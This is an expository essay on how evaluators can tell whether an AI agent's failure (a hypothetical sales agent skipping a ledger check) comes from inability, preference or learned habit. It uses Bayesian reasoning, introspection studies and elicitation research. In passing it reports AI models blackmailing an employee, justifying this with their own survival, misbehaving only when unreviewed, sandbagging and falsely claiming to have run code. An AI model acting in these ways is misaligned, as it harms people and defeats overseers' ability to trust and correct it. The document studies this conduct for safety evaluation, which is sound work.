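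AI safety evaluators often contrast a model's capabilities with its propensities, meaning what it is disposed to do. "Propensity" usually covers both preferences and tendencies. The sales agent, for example, has a strong propensity to skip the check whether it does so to save time or because a table triggers it to submit. Some evaluators explicitly use the term only for which behaviours a model prioritises, regardless of its motives.

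Others use "propensity" for a measured rate. Kutasov and colleagues report that training reduced the "propensity for misalignment" from 22% to 15%, meaning how often the model misbehaved in their tests. A rate like this can also depend on capability. A model that can't write a convincing threat may never blackmail anyone, and a model that learns more facts may give more true answers without becoming more inclined to be honest. Schulz and Scheuber use "disposition" more narrowly, for what a machine does when its abilities are intact. This excludes failures caused by inability but includes both preferences and tendencies.

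A propensity score, whether a simple rate or a position on a scale, can therefore help predict how often a behaviour will recur under similar conditions. It does not indicate whether the behaviour would stop if its outcome changed.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A critic could object that preferences are dispositions too, since preferring a quick finish is at least partly a disposition to choose one. If tendencies are also dispositions, the two may differ only in how sensitive they are to outcomes.

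Animal research supports part of this objection. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, ordinary mice responded to devaluation both under a reward schedule meant to encourage goal-directed action and under one meant to encourage habit, but they responded more under the first. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* measures such differences with a devaluation index:

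index = (V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of times a rat presses the lever for a food that is still valuable, and D is the number of times it presses the lever for the devalued food. A rat that presses 40 times for the valuable food and 10 times for the devalued one has an index of 0.6. If it presses both levers equally often, its index is 0.

Developers could calculate a similar index for the sales agent from its submission rates. If it submitted in 90% of runs when submitting ended the run early, and in 60% when it did not, the index would be (90 − 60) / (90 + 60), or 0.2. That would suggest that a preference for finishing early may explain some submissions, but that the agent would make the rest even if they did not end the run early.

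So the critic is right that there need not be a sharp boundary between a preference and a learned tendency. But a difference of degree can still matter, because it affects how well each repair works. Removing the advantage of finishing early helps more when the agent has a stronger preference for doing so, and removing the table helps more when the learned tendency is stronger.

A harder version of the objection is that a preference might be just a large collection of learned rules, including one for what to do when the agent is told that a report is worthless. An agent with enough such rules would pass a devaluation test. Researchers can make this explanation less plausible by removing the outcome's value in ways the agent is unlikely to have encountered in training, or by giving the agent an unfamiliar way to reach the same outcome. If the agent keeps adjusting correctly, they can predict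 its behaviour more simply by attributing a preference to it than by adding more rules to the list.

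## Why behaviour alone does not settle the explanation

Telling a preference from a long list of learned rules is hard, and this is one case of a wider problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences if there is no limit on how irrationally the agent may plan. The paper is about machines that infer people's values from their behaviour, but the proof applies to other agents too.

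### One policy, many explanations

The proof uses three objects. A policy, π, lists what the agent does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which is higher the more the agent likes that action there. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function together account for the behaviour if

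p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner returns π when given R. One example is the planner that ignores R and always returns π.

Consider an agent that never presses a button, and let the reward for leaving the button alone be 0. At least three accounts fit:

- The agent dislikes the result of pressing (a reward of −1) and plans well, so it takes the action with the higher reward.
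- The agent likes the result (a reward of +1) but plans perversely, so it takes the action with the lower reward.
- The agent is indifferent (a reward of 0) and follows a fixed rule never to press.

Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows its whole policy and can predict every action it will take.

The perverse planner is an example of a general trick. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also make the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest, the behaviour stays the same. In symbols, if −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for every account of what an agent wants, there is another that fits the same behaviour but says the agent wants the opposite.

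The sales agent raises the same difficulty in a less extreme form. Its record of unchecked reports fits all three explanations. An agent that wants to check reports but can't is a much more believable bad planner than one that aims for the worse result.

### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They argue in four steps:

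1. A program that contains a planner and a reward function can generate the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a trivial pair. One such pair combines a fixed rule with a reward of 0 for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and has the planner take the most rewarding action.
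3. The trivial pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.
4. A pair that people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to record how much each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to get details like this right.

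The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. A person's actual values and planning may be what produce their behaviour, so a reasonable pair might be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The trivial pairs would then be slightly longer. The fourth step's reasoning would also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, which few people would accept, because a physicist could describe the universe with an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

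This objection does not rule out the mirror image. Reversing two signs makes a program barely more complex, so simplicity gives no useful reason to think that the button agent dislikes the result of pressing rather than likes it.

### Charity and assumptions about rationality

People still work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and do, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

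Philosophers have tried to spell out such assumptions. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret someone only if we take most of their beliefs to be true and consistent, a requirement known as the principle of charity. David Lewis asked in 1974 how an observer who knew all the physical facts about a man could work out his beliefs and desires. Lewis answered that the interpretation should make the man's actions rational given his beliefs and desires, and that these should be the ones a person with his history ought to have. The first requirement rules out the perverse button agent, which would always have to choose the action that was worse by its own standards.

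The principle of charity helps less with the sales agent, because none of the three explanations makes the agent perverse. If anything, charity favours the preference explanation, since an agent that wants to finish early is getting what it wants. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, an agent can fail to reach a goal it is able to reach without wanting to fail. It is also unclear what a system with a language model's history ought to want.

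Computer scientists have made the assumption of rationality precise. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour. A common version assumes that the agent is "noisily rational", meaning that it makes random mistakes but chooses better options more often. If V is the value the agent places on an action, then

P(submit) = e^V(submit) / (e^V(submit) + e^V(check))

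If the sales agent submits without checking in 95% of runs, the formula implies that it values submitting about 2.9 units more than checking. If it does so in every run, the best estimate of the difference is infinite. The estimate would also be infinite for an agent that couldn't check at all. The formula treats every systematic failure as a strong preference because it allows only for random mistakes. Other methods improve on this by estimating particular biases, such as short-sightedness, along with the preferences, but they can detect only the biases that researchers thought to include.

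Developers therefore have to assume something, but they can choose an assumption under which each explanation could be shown to be wrong. The definitions of capability, preference and tendency already allow this, because they concern what an agent would do if the conditions changed. The sales agent's developers don't know its whole policy. They have seen what it does many times, but only in one situation, so they can still learn something by putting it in a new one.

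### Bayes' rule and the value of an intervention

Bayes' rule shows how much they could learn. If E is an explanation and D is a new observation, then

P(E | D) = P(D | E) × P(E) / P(D)

P(E) is the probability of the explanation before the observation, and P(D | E) is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true. P(D) is the sum of P(D | E) × P(E) over all explanations.

Suppose the developers start by giving inability, preference and tendency a probability of one third each. The agent then submits another unchecked report. If this was equally likely under all three explanations, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the same number and divides by the same total, so each stays at one third, however many such failures follow.

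Repeated failures can favour one explanation over another if the explanations predict different failure rates. If inability predicted failure in every run, and preference and learned tendency each predicted it in 95% of runs, then 100 failures in a row would favour inability over either of the others by about 170 to one. But developers rarely know these rates in advance, and a strong learned tendency could also produce a failure every time.

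Now suppose the harness inserts a hint after the table, reminding the agent to compare its totals with the ledger, and the agent does so correctly. The developers might judge that this had a probability of 0.05 if the agent were unable to check, because a reminder supplies no skill. They might put it at 0.3 if the agent favoured finishing early, since it might or might not give way to the reminder, and at 0.6 if it had learned to submit after the table, since the hint interrupts the usual sequence. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones:

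- P(D) = (0.05 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.317
- Inability: (0.05 / 3) / 0.317 ≈ 0.05
- Preference: (0.3 / 3) / 0.317 ≈ 0.32
- Tendency: (0.6 / 3) / 0.317 ≈ 0.63

The model's success after the hint is strong evidence against inability, because success was 12 times as probable under tendency as under inability. It only weakly favours tendency over preference, since the ratio there is two to one and rests on a guess about how an agent in a hurry responds to reminders. If the developers had also set the probability of success under preference at 0.6, preference and tendency would have tied at 0.48.

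A second intervention can separate preference from tendency. The developers remove the hint and make every run last the same number of steps, so that skipping the check saves no time. The agent still skips it. If the developers give this result a probability of 0.95 under inability, 0.1 under preference and 0.9 under tendency, the updated probabilities are about 0.08 for inability, 0.05 for preference and 0.87 for tendency.

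Bayes' rule divides belief only among the explanations we list. If the real cause is a contradictory instruction that nobody listed, the calculation will still give a confident answer. The rule also can't separate an account from its mirror image, because the two give every observation the same probability. Only the starting probabilities can favour one over the other, and an assumption such as charity can inform those.

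### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the same reasoning to several kinds of change. Each entry describes how we would expect the sales agent to behave if that explanation were the only cause.

| Change | Unable to check | Favours finishing early | Learned to submit after the table | Predictions that coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with the skill: a tool lines up the two files | Checks correctly | Submits unchecked, unless the tool makes checking almost instant | Submits unchecked | Preference and tendency |
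| Help with remembering: a reminder follows the table | Fails the check | May check | Often checks | Preference and tendency, in part |
| Stakes: skipping the check no longer shortens the run | Fails the check | Checks | Submits unchecked | Inability and tendency |
| History: the totals are in the context, but not as a table | Fails the check | Submits unchecked | May check | Inability and preference |
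| Irrelevant wording: the request is rephrased with the same meaning | Fails the check | Submits unchecked | Submits unchecked, unless the old wording was part of the trigger | Usually all three |

No single test separates all three explanations. The tool test distinguishes inability from the other two, changing the stakes distinguishes preference, and changing the history distinguishes learned tendency. Developers therefore need at least two of these tests to tell all three explanations apart.

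The change of wording is a necessary control, even though all the explanations usually predict that the behaviour will stay the same. Every other change also alters the text that the model reads, and any new text might change its behaviour. If the agent checks in 20% of runs after a neutral rephrasing and in 22% after a change of stakes, the second result is very little evidence that the stakes matter.

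### Asking the model

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has only behaviour to work from. Researchers can also ask a language model for its reasons, read its chain of thought, measure its internal activity, and sometimes find out how developers trained it. The model's answers and chain of thought are outputs too, so they are also part of its behaviour. They help explain an action only if the process that produced the action also influenced what the model wrote about it.

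Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-reports in a case where they knew the right answers. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. For each character, they drew five random weights that set how much it cared about features like ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights.

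The researchers estimated the models' learned weights from their new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to report those weights. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, and also improved reports about choices that the fine-tuning had not covered.

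A model can learn a behaviour long before it can report that behaviour accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen3-32B and tested it at different points in training. Early on, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82. But its reports, though confident, were a poor guide to its choices, with a correlation of only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

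Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal sign that a model's reports can be trusted. They measured how much each part of the weights added in training contributed to the model's decisions and, separately, to its reports. The similarity between the two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. The ranges overlapped, so the test can distinguish the groups but can't yet establish whether an individual model's reports are accurate.

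Even accurate reports may not come from a model examining itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels calculated from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. In another test, four open models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal states when only the prompt had changed. The random weights in Plunkett's experiment guard well against guessing from the input, but Plunkett and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe the weights without introspecting.

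These experiments measure how strongly a model weighs certain features, which presupposes that it weighs them. They don't test whether a model can tell a preference from a habit. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking". That description is correct whether the models value large prizes or have simply learned to pick the riskier option. Similarly, if the sales agent described itself as hasty, the developers still wouldn't know whether it preferred to act quickly or had simply learned to do so.

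### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought seems more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before acting, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers planted a hint about the answer to a question, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on it less than 20% of the time. A model's values can also affect its answer without appearing in its chain of thought.

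A model can also make the opposite error and state a reason that makes no difference to its decision. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI can blackmail an employee. Some chains of thought included statements that the model's survival mattered most. To test whether those statements affected the decision, the researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each model. They cut each chain at a given sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared the outcomes of chains that expressed the sentence's meaning with those of chains that never did.

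Removing the models' statements about survival barely changed what the models did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between outcomes with and without the statements was about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest kind to remove, because the models seldom wrote them again. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

This is good evidence that the written statements didn't drive the decision. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because a preference for survival could guide a model that never mentions it. The same researchers showed that an unmentioned influence can work through the text. They took chains of thought that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned it, and gave the opening sentences to the same model without the hint. The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, because the hint had influenced many small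 steps without being evident in any single sentence.

If the sales agent wrote "time is short, so I will submit now", its developers could use this method to remove the sentence and resample. If the agent still submitted every time, they would have little reason to treat the sentence as the cause, but they would not know whether an unstated preference or a habit was responsible.

### Looking inside, and looking back at training

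Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to calculate a utility for each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the activations. On tasks left out of its training, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

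A probe might succeed just by recognising the subject of a task, so the researchers changed Gemma's preferences and kept the tasks the same. When Gemma had its normal persona, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to act as an evil character, the order reversed. The order did not reverse for a comparison probe trained on another model's encoding of the same text.

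They also added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other, which raised the chance that Gemma would choose the first task to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

These results suggest that Gemma represents how favourable a task is and uses that when it chooses. They are hard to explain if it follows a separate fixed rule for each task. However, the same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen, and the probe transferred imperfectly between personas. The experiment also tested single choices between tasks, whereas the sales agent fails partway through a longer job.

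Internal evidence also requires assumptions, because researchers must decide what counts as a preference inside a network. Gilg and colleagues counted a representation as a preference if it predicts choices, changes when the model's evaluation changes, and alters choices when researchers alter it. These criteria are sensible and much more demanding than a fit to past behaviour.

Training history can supply better starting probabilities for Bayes' rule. Finding thousands of training examples in which a submission followed a table would make a tendency more likely, while finding a penalty for long runs would make a preference more likely. But the same training can produce different results. Atkinson's early and late models learned from the same kind of examples and made similar choices, yet only the later one could describe those choices. Even Plunkett's attempt to instil particular weights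 succeeded only approximately, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended and learned weights. Outsiders also rarely have access to the training data of leading models.

### The dispute over scheming

The same problem of inference has divided researchers who study "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

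Researchers who taught apes to sign told impressive stories, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But they seldom counted how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, who led the project with the chimpanzee Nim, recorded every session and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. A simpler explanation than language was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

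Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the research on scheming. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that assumes beliefs and intentions. Several of their examples are failures to rule out a simpler explanation:

- A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent's program. The model may just have played badly.
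- In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed the models to give wrong answers. The result shows that models follow instructions.
- Models that wavered between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown had received conflicting goals. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a model wavers in the same way when it must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better.

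The dessert test is a good idea because it keeps the conflict but removes the threat of shutdown. If the model wavered just as much, we wouldn't need a special attachment to staying on to explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment made a similar comparison by varying the instructions and the timing.

Summerfield and colleagues also recommend not attributing behaviour to complex mental processes when a simpler account is available. This tends to favour explanations based on habit or error, just as charity tends to favour those based on preference. Neither principle is evidence about a particular model, and a researcher who applied either one strictly could reach a conclusion about the sales agent without running a test. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the studies were too weak to support strong claims either way about whether models can scheme.

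Järviniemi, a researcher at the same institute, replied in a 2026 essay that partly agrees and partly defends the earlier work. Järviniemi separates three claims. The first is that current safety training is good enough to stop models from acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. The second is that it isn't, for whatever reason. The third is that it isn't, for the reason theorists have long feared, such as a model resisting shutdown because it reasons that it can't achieve its goals once it is off.

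Järviniemi argues that the blackmail experiments are strong evidence against the first claim. A single clear case is enough for that, even in a contrived scenario. But the experiments don't distinguish the second claim from the third, because role-play or some easily corrected quirk could produce the same blackmail. To tell them apart, researchers have to build explicit models of how the AI makes decisions, state what each one predicts, and test those predictions in situations they didn't use to build the models. Järviniemi acknowledges that the institute's first study along these lines, a statistical analysis of many varied scenarios, falls short of that standard.

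The defence of the blackmail experiments is convincing within its limits, although critics of the scenario doubt that such a bizarre situation has a clearly wrong answer. The proposal about prediction is more important for diagnosing failures because it replaces an argument over words like "pretending" with a test that could show one side to be wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that two models of an agent's decisions could predict its behaviour equally well in every situation and still attribute different preferences to it. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know what the agent will do next. It can matter to developers who plan to retrain the agent, because a policy describes what the agent does with its present weights, not how it will change when the weights do. The sales agent's developers could therefore use retraining as another test. If they removed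 a reward for short runs and trained the agent further, a preference for finishing early and a habit of submitting after tables might fade at different rates, even if the two had been indistinguishable before.

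## Experiments that change the help a model gets

The sales agent's developers can test whether it is able to check the ledger by giving it more help. Researchers call this elicitation, and they do it by changing a model's prompts, tools, sampling or training to get its best performance. If the agent then checks the ledger reliably, it has the capability under those conditions. If it still fails, the developers know only that these attempts did not find the capability.

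Help also adds something to the situation, so each kind of success leaves a question open:

| Help | For the sales agent | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | The system prompt explains how to match account codes with region names | Whether it could work out the matching itself |
| Hint | A reminder to compare the totals follows the table | Whether it would check without the reminder |
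| Tool | A program lines up the two files | Whether it could line them up unaided |
| Larger output limit | It may write more and take more steps | Whether it can finish within the usual limit |
| Repeated sampling | The developers run the same task 50 times | Whether it can succeed reliably |
| Fine-tuning | The developers train it on correct ledger checks | Whether the training taught it the skill |

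Developers should add one kind of help at a time to find the cause of a failure, but combine several kinds to find the most an agent can do. Combining them can make a large difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

### Asking for the missing behaviour

The simplest way to help a model is to ask for the behaviour outright. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 responses from GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Half of the prompts asked for stories and half for practical advice, on ten themes such as time pressure and conflict between people. Shigemura looked for responses in which divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or something similar solved the problem, and found none (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.2%).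 But when Shigemura asked for examples of such solutions in separate prompts, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 trials (80% to 87%, depending on the model).

Ignorance of such solutions therefore doesn't explain their absence, but the evidence shows little more than that. Shigemura describes the 90 trials as exploratory, and counted the results after the fact without a registered plan. One person classified all 300 responses and treated ambiguous cases as absences. Listing miracles is also easier than writing a good story that depends on one. A closer test would keep the story prompt and add a sentence permitting supernatural endings. Shigemura calls the absence "suppression", but miracles may simply be unlikely when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

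Researchers can also test whether a model recognises the behaviour it left out. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians gave each conversation a weighted list of criteria for a good reply, such as directing the person to a suitable crisis service. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource or safety step on the list.

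A model might omit a step because it can't tell a reply that includes the step from one that doesn't. To test this, the researchers took 22 of the models and 120 of the conversations, which gave 3,922 criterion units, each a criterion that one model's reply had failed. They then did two things:

1. They showed the model its own reply beside a clinician's reply that met the criterion, in random order and without labels, and asked which was the better message to send.
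2. They showed it the same pair with the criterion written out, and asked which reply met it.

After they set aside inconsistent answers and one model that proved a poor judge, 3,687 units from 21 models remained. Each share below is a fraction of the failed criteria's total weight.

| Result | Share of weight |
|---|---|
| The model preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own lacked | 7.1% |
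| It preferred the clinician's reply without naming what its own lacked | 3.9% |
| It could tell which reply met the criterion, but did not prefer that reply | 85.0% |
| It could not tell which reply met the criterion | 4.1% |

The last row, which Rein and colleagues call discrimination failure, accounts for a small share of the omissions. A model that guesses between two replies will be right half the time, so the true share could be about twice as large, but most of the omissions would still be unexplained.

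The researchers say these results do not establish why the original replies omitted anything, because the test measures preferences between finished replies. Choosing the better of two replies is easier than writing it. The researchers took 300 conversations in which a model had preferred the clinician's reply and named the missing behaviour, gave the model its own account, and asked for a new reply. The new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time.

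It is also unclear what the models were preferring. They chose the alternative more often when it was longer than their own reply. They also chose it 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, compared with 10.4% when the clinician had. Length can't be the whole explanation, since they kept their own reply in 92.8% of pairs of similar length. In 39.4% of their written justifications about resources, the models argued that leaving the item out was right, and the study can't show whether they or the clinicians had the better judgement.

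The 85.0% could mean that models prefer to omit these steps, but it could also reflect habit, because a model that left out a crisis line from habit might also approve of a reply in its usual style. If the sales agent picked out the better of two transcripts, its developers would learn that it can recognise when a check is missing, but not whether it can carry out that check.

### Longer outputs and larger budgets

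Some failures occur because the model reaches its token limit before giving a final answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave models from two families the same 150 maths problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Three Qwen models failed this way in 49 of 450 responses, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. An ordinary accuracy score would count these responses as wrong.

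With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models always finished. Of the five responses that had stopped short, three now reached correct answers and two reached wrong ones, according to an automatic grader. Five cases are too few to estimate a general rate, and Yang and Hou did not run the Qwen models on the maths problems with the longer limit, so nobody knows how many of the 49 would have become correct.

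For agents, the token limit usually covers a whole run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual amounts. It also had models summarise the older parts of their record and let them submit up to 999 answers. Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and several other areas. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may underestimate the newest models most.

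In one version, the models received feedback on whether each submission was correct, while in the other they received only confirmation that the software had saved it. Feedback on correctness gives a model more than extra time, because it lets the model eliminate wrong answers. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from one exam-style benchmark, since those would have been easy to answer by elimination.

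If a score stays flat as the budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, or the set-up may still be holding it back through timeouts, poor summaries or too few chances to revise. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. A larger budget alone would probably not help the sales agent much, because the agent ends each run itself by submitting.

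### What one success in fifty runs is worth

If a model succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the sales agent completes a sound check in 5% of runs. The chance that it fails in all 50 runs is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

Whether this counts as capability depends partly on how easy it is to succeed by luck. If the task is to name the one region out of 20 whose total is wrong, an agent that picks a region at random will be right 5% of the time and has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 runs. If the task is to state the exact size of the discrepancy, a lucky guess is very unlikely, so even one success is good evidence that the agent can sometimes make the comparison. But one success in 50 runs would still fall short of the reliable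 success that capability requires, unless the agent attempted the check in only a few of those runs.

An average success rate can also mislead. Imagine 100 reports on which the agent succeeds 5% of the time overall. If its chance is 5% on each report, 50 runs per report should produce at least one success on about 92 of them. If it always succeeds on five reports and never on the others, the number stays at five however many runs it gets. Researchers therefore need several runs of each task before they can predict what more attempts will achieve.

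With 95% confidence, even fifty failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 6%, and only for the prompt and tools the agent had in those runs.

### Whether fine-tuning uncovers a skill or teaches it

Fine-tuning can reach abilities that prompts miss, because it changes the model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning worked when the researchers had good demonstrations of the task, and it could also unlock other abilities, including some locked with different passwords. It could be unreliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to write if a model's hidden skill exceeds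 their own.

The sales agent's developers don't know in advance whether it can compare files. If they train it on correct ledger checks and it improves, they may have taught it to do so. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes elicitation as making behaviour that a model can already reach more likely, and creation as expanding what it can reach. The training method does not determine which happens. Demonstrations can teach behaviour that the model would never have produced, and reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour that it could already produce.

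A better clue is how much the model has to learn. "What is 2 + 2?" has several true answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One example can be enough to show which is wanted, and a model that needs only that example already knew how to add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the amount learned as

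EDL = sum over all training examples of (Lᵢ − L)

Lᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example. The loss is higher when the model gave the right answer a lower probability. L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the sales agent's loss starts at 3 bits and ends at 0.2. If the loss drops to 0.2 after the first of 100 examples, the total is 2.8 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100, the total is about 140 bits, and the training has probably taught the agent something.

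There is no agreed threshold between the two. Donoway and colleagues support their account with simplified mathematical examples, and they warn that a quick early gain may come from learning the format of the answers. They show that EDL averages zero when the training answers are random, because nothing in them carries over to new cases. The sales agent's developers could similarly train a copy on reports with shuffled answers. That copy could learn the layout of a ledger check but nothing about comparing totals, so any improvement both the copy and the agent showed would not be evidence of the skill.

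Developers also need a baseline for the agent's learning to tell whether training uncovered a behaviour or taught it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. They also trained matching controls that never misbehaved. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the two groups. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on open examples of the misbehaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. The copies with the hidden behaviour adopted it faster than their controls.

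The other control keeps the model and changes what it learns. An earlier search had found prompts that made a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, falsely report that it had run some code. It had found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour and calculated

R = score after training a fraction of the adjustable weights / score after training all of them

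With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for inventing results and 0.00 for the other two. Training all the weights removed this difference, so a developer who fine-tuned the whole model in the usual way would have missed it.

Kane and colleagues looked for hidden tendencies in models that could already perform the behaviours, but the same design should also work for skills. The sales agent's developers could find a similar model that is known to be unable to compare files, then train both models on the same examples of comparing files. If the agent needed far less training, it probably had most of the skill already. It might also just be a faster learner, so the developers should check this by training both models on an unrelated skill that neither has.

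Slow learning is weaker evidence. Of the five hidden behaviours, the closest to skipping a ledger check was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list of jobs. With 5% of the parameters, even the copy that had this behaviour struggled to learn it from the examples.

### Supplying or corrupting the earlier steps

A model may also fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. *STaD* (2026) gives models some of the intermediate reasoning and finds that they then solve more problems, with larger gains on two harder benchmarks than on an easy one. A further experiment indicated that the gains did not come from leaked answers. But the method counts a problem as solved if the model solves any assisted version of it, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempts.

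Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, make the comparison more exact. They split ten tasks about images and videos into 46 smaller ones and recorded which depend on which. For a task X, they measure

Cap(X; a) = P(X is correct | do(earlier steps = a))

The "do" means that the researchers set the state of the earlier steps themselves, by putting answers in the prompt. The result is the model's natural capability if they supply no answers, its intrinsic capability if they supply correct answers, and its resilience capability if they supply wrong ones.

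Across 12 models, natural capability on reasoning tasks averaged 0.41, the lowest of four categories. Giving the models correct answers to earlier steps raised it to 0.72 and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial tasks, the same help raised it only from 0.56 to 0.67. More than half of the reasoning errors therefore depended on earlier steps, though someone looking only at an ordinary score would have concluded that reasoning was the models' main weakness.

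A related formula measures how much one step contributes:

S = (P(correct with the step supplied) − P(correct without it)) / (1 − P(correct without it))

In a six-part example, supplying the answer to one step raised success on the final part from 0.27 to 0.65. S is therefore 0.38 / 0.73, or about 0.52, which means that the answer removed about half of the failures, even though that step was not the hardest for the models.

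Surprisingly, ten of the 12 models did better on reasoning tasks when given wrong earlier answers than when given none. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can help structure the reasoning. If a hint helps the sales agent, its developers should therefore try a hint with the same form but useless content. If both work equally well, the agent didn't need the information in the original hint.

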